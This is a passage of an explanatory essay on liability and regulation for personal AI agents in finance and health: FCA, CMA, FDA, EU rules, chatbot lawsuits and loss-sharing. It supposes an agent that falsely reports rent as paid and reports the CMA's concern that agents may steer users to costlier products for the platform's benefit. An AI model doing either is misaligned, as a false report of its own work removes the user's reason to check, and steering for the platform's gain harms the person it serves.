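Some agents may need authorization at launch, and others may need it later as they gain abilities (Albu, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, 2026). The FCA is most concerned about agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale. At firms it already regulates, the business and its senior managers remain responsible (Professional Adviser, *FCA warning on agentic AI*, 2026). This makes it clearer whom the regulator can punish, but it doesn't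 create a new right to a refund.

In March 2026, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, published guidance for businesses called *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents*. It says companies are responsible if their agent does something illegal. The CMA can fine a company up to 10% of its global turnover for misleading a customer, whether a human or an AI did it (Ashurst, *Free agent?*).

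The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* looks at agents that shop and book for people. According to daily.dev's news summary, *CMA warns AI agents may not be faithful servants*, the main concerns are that agents may steer users toward expensive products that benefit the platform, and that people who rely on agents too much may stop scrutinizing the agents' decisions. The CMA proposed no new rules because consumer law already covers decisions made with AI.

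That law is more useful against conflicts of interest than against honest mistakes. If a shop's agent deceives Ruth about a blood-pressure cuff, the shop is responsible. If the maker of her own agent hides a commission that led the agent to a more expensive cuff, she may also have a case. But if her agent misreads the size chart, perhaps nobody has misled her.

On 30 October, the CMA, the FCA and the regulators for data protection and communications issued a joint statement on how existing law applies to personal agents. Their cooperation matters because a single purchase can involve several regulators. For example, Ruth's agent might share her medical data with a shop that then misleads her and takes a payment from her bank.

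### When a health assistant becomes a medical device

Under American regulation, health software generally counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, but not if it only encourages a healthy lifestyle. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on wellness products and gave the makers of wearables more freedom.

Under the revised guidance, a noninvasive wearable that estimates blood pressure or blood sugar can count as a wellness product only if its maker does not present it as a substitute for an approved device and its output does not guide treatment. The product may suggest that a user see a health professional when a reading falls outside the normal range for wellness use, but it must not name a disease or call the reading abnormal.

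| What an assistant tells the user | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| You slept an hour less than usual this week | Wellness |
| Your estimated blood pressure is outside its usual range, and a health professional may be able to help | Possibly wellness, if the product meets the FDA's other conditions |
| This pattern suggests hypertension | Medical device |
| Take a second tablet tonight | Medical device |

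The same measurement can count as wellness information or fall under medical-device rules, depending on its intended use. A blood-pressure estimate might be wellness information for a healthy runner, but Ruth already has hypertension. If a company sold her an assistant to judge whether her tablets were working, the assistant would be helping to manage a disease, so it would be a device. Jean's sensor and any software that calculates her insulin dose are also devices.

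A general assistant that reads medical records is harder to classify. OpenAI says that Health in ChatGPT isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment, but people will ask it what their results mean. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports medical decisions, but only if it is for health professionals. An assistant for patients doesn't qualify, so its regulatory status depends largely on whether the FDA accepts the maker's description of its purpose.

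Whether a product counts as a medical device also affects what the public learns about its failures. Makers of medical devices must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, which is why we have counts for the faulty glucose sensors. A company whose assistant falls outside the device rules has no such duty. If its assistant gave 500 people the same dangerous advice about ketoacidosis, each of them might think it was an isolated mistake.

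### Lawsuits over chatbots and health

FDA rules govern what a company may sell, but they don't compensate the people it harms. Those people usually have to sue. The best-known cases about chatbots and health concern suicide. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a companion chatbot after her 14-year-old son died. A federal judge in Florida ruled in May 2025 that she could pursue claims that the app was a defective product. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case won't produce a verdict.

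In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicide. OpenAI has denied responsibility, arguing in part that he broke its terms of use by misusing the product. That defense is a version of the argument that the user accepted the risk.

Neither case tests what would happen if an assistant misread Jean's glucose chart. She would have to show that the answer came from a defect or from carelessness, that she relied on it, and that she would otherwise have avoided the harm. The last point could be hard to prove, because the company would say that she ignored its advice to consult a doctor.

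Europeans injured by software may soon find it easier to get compensation. A new EU product liability directive covers software, including AI, that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect and the harm it caused, but not that the company was careless. The directive covers physical and psychological injury but not purely financial losses, so it wouldn't cover Ruth's $900.

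### What the EU requires of human overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that make high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system safely. They also need to be aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly.

Article 14 applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. These include software that assesses people's creditworthiness, and AI medical devices that need approval from an outside body. An AI system that adjusts insulin doses would probably qualify. Handling money, such as by paying rent or buying shares for its owner, doesn't by itself make an agent high-risk.

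Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026. In May, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for systems such as those used for credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The Act also requires organizations that use a high-risk system to assign oversight to competent, trained people. It exempts people who use AI for personal, nonprofessional activities. That is sensible, since it would be absurd to fine Ruth for skipping her payday check. But it leaves Ruth as the only overseer of an agent that spends her savings, whereas a bank using AI to assess her for a loan must assign a trained one. If her agent counted as high-risk, its maker would still have to design it so that a person could oversee it.

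### Who should pay?

Brokers' disclaimers reflect one answer, that users should bear the loss because they chose the agent, accepted the risk and hold the controls. There are good reasons for this view. Only Ruth knows that her rent has gone up, and only she can decide how much she can afford to lose. If providers refunded every loss, users would have less reason to set limits, and careful customers would pay for careless ones through higher prices. The argument is strongest for investments, because if Sam could keep his agent's gains while Robinhood covered its losses, he would have a strong incentive to let it take big risks.

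The opposing view is that providers should bear losses that users predictably fail to notice. Accepting a warning on a sign-up page doesn't make users better at spotting errors. Giving them the power to approve or reject an agent's actions may not help much either, since most of Anthropic's testers approved a plainly dangerous command. Providers choose the default settings and can see the same fault across thousands of accounts.

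A useful way to decide who should bear a loss is to ask who could have prevented it most cheaply. Suppose a fault costs each of 100,000 customers $2 a month. If a monthly check takes $5 worth of time, each customer would spend $60 a year to save at most $24, so it makes sense not to check. Together they lose $2.4 million a year. If the provider could find the fault with $200,000 of testing, it should, but it has much more reason to do so if it must pay for the losses.

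By the same test, Ruth should bear the loss if she forgot to tell her agent about a rent increase, because one message would have prevented it. The agent's maker should bear most of the $900 sent to the plumber, because its software picked the wrong name from a correct list. The maker should bear even more if the agent then reported the rent as paid, because the false report removed Ruth's reason to check. Sam should bear ordinary market losses, but not losses from a trade that broke his written limits.

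Regulation E offers a model for sharing losses, with its $50 and $500 limits and its 60-day deadline. A similar rule for agents could make the provider responsible for errors but increase the customer's share of the loss if she ignored a clear alert from her bank. The provider would have to hand over its records, since Ruth can't prove what the agent did from what she can see.

Full refunds would raise prices, though perhaps not by much. If one customer in 1,000 lost $500 each month, refunds would cost 50 cents per customer a month, a tenth of the $5 a month that the typical respondent to Wheeler and colleagues' survey would pay. The true cost could be several times higher, particularly if refunds attracted false claims. A cap on refunds would make the cost more predictable, but people with the largest losses would not be fully repaid.

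Mills argues that if a financial firm can't tell who would pay for an outside agent's mistake, it will probably ask the customer to confirm every step. Ruth would then be back to approving requests she has stopped reading.
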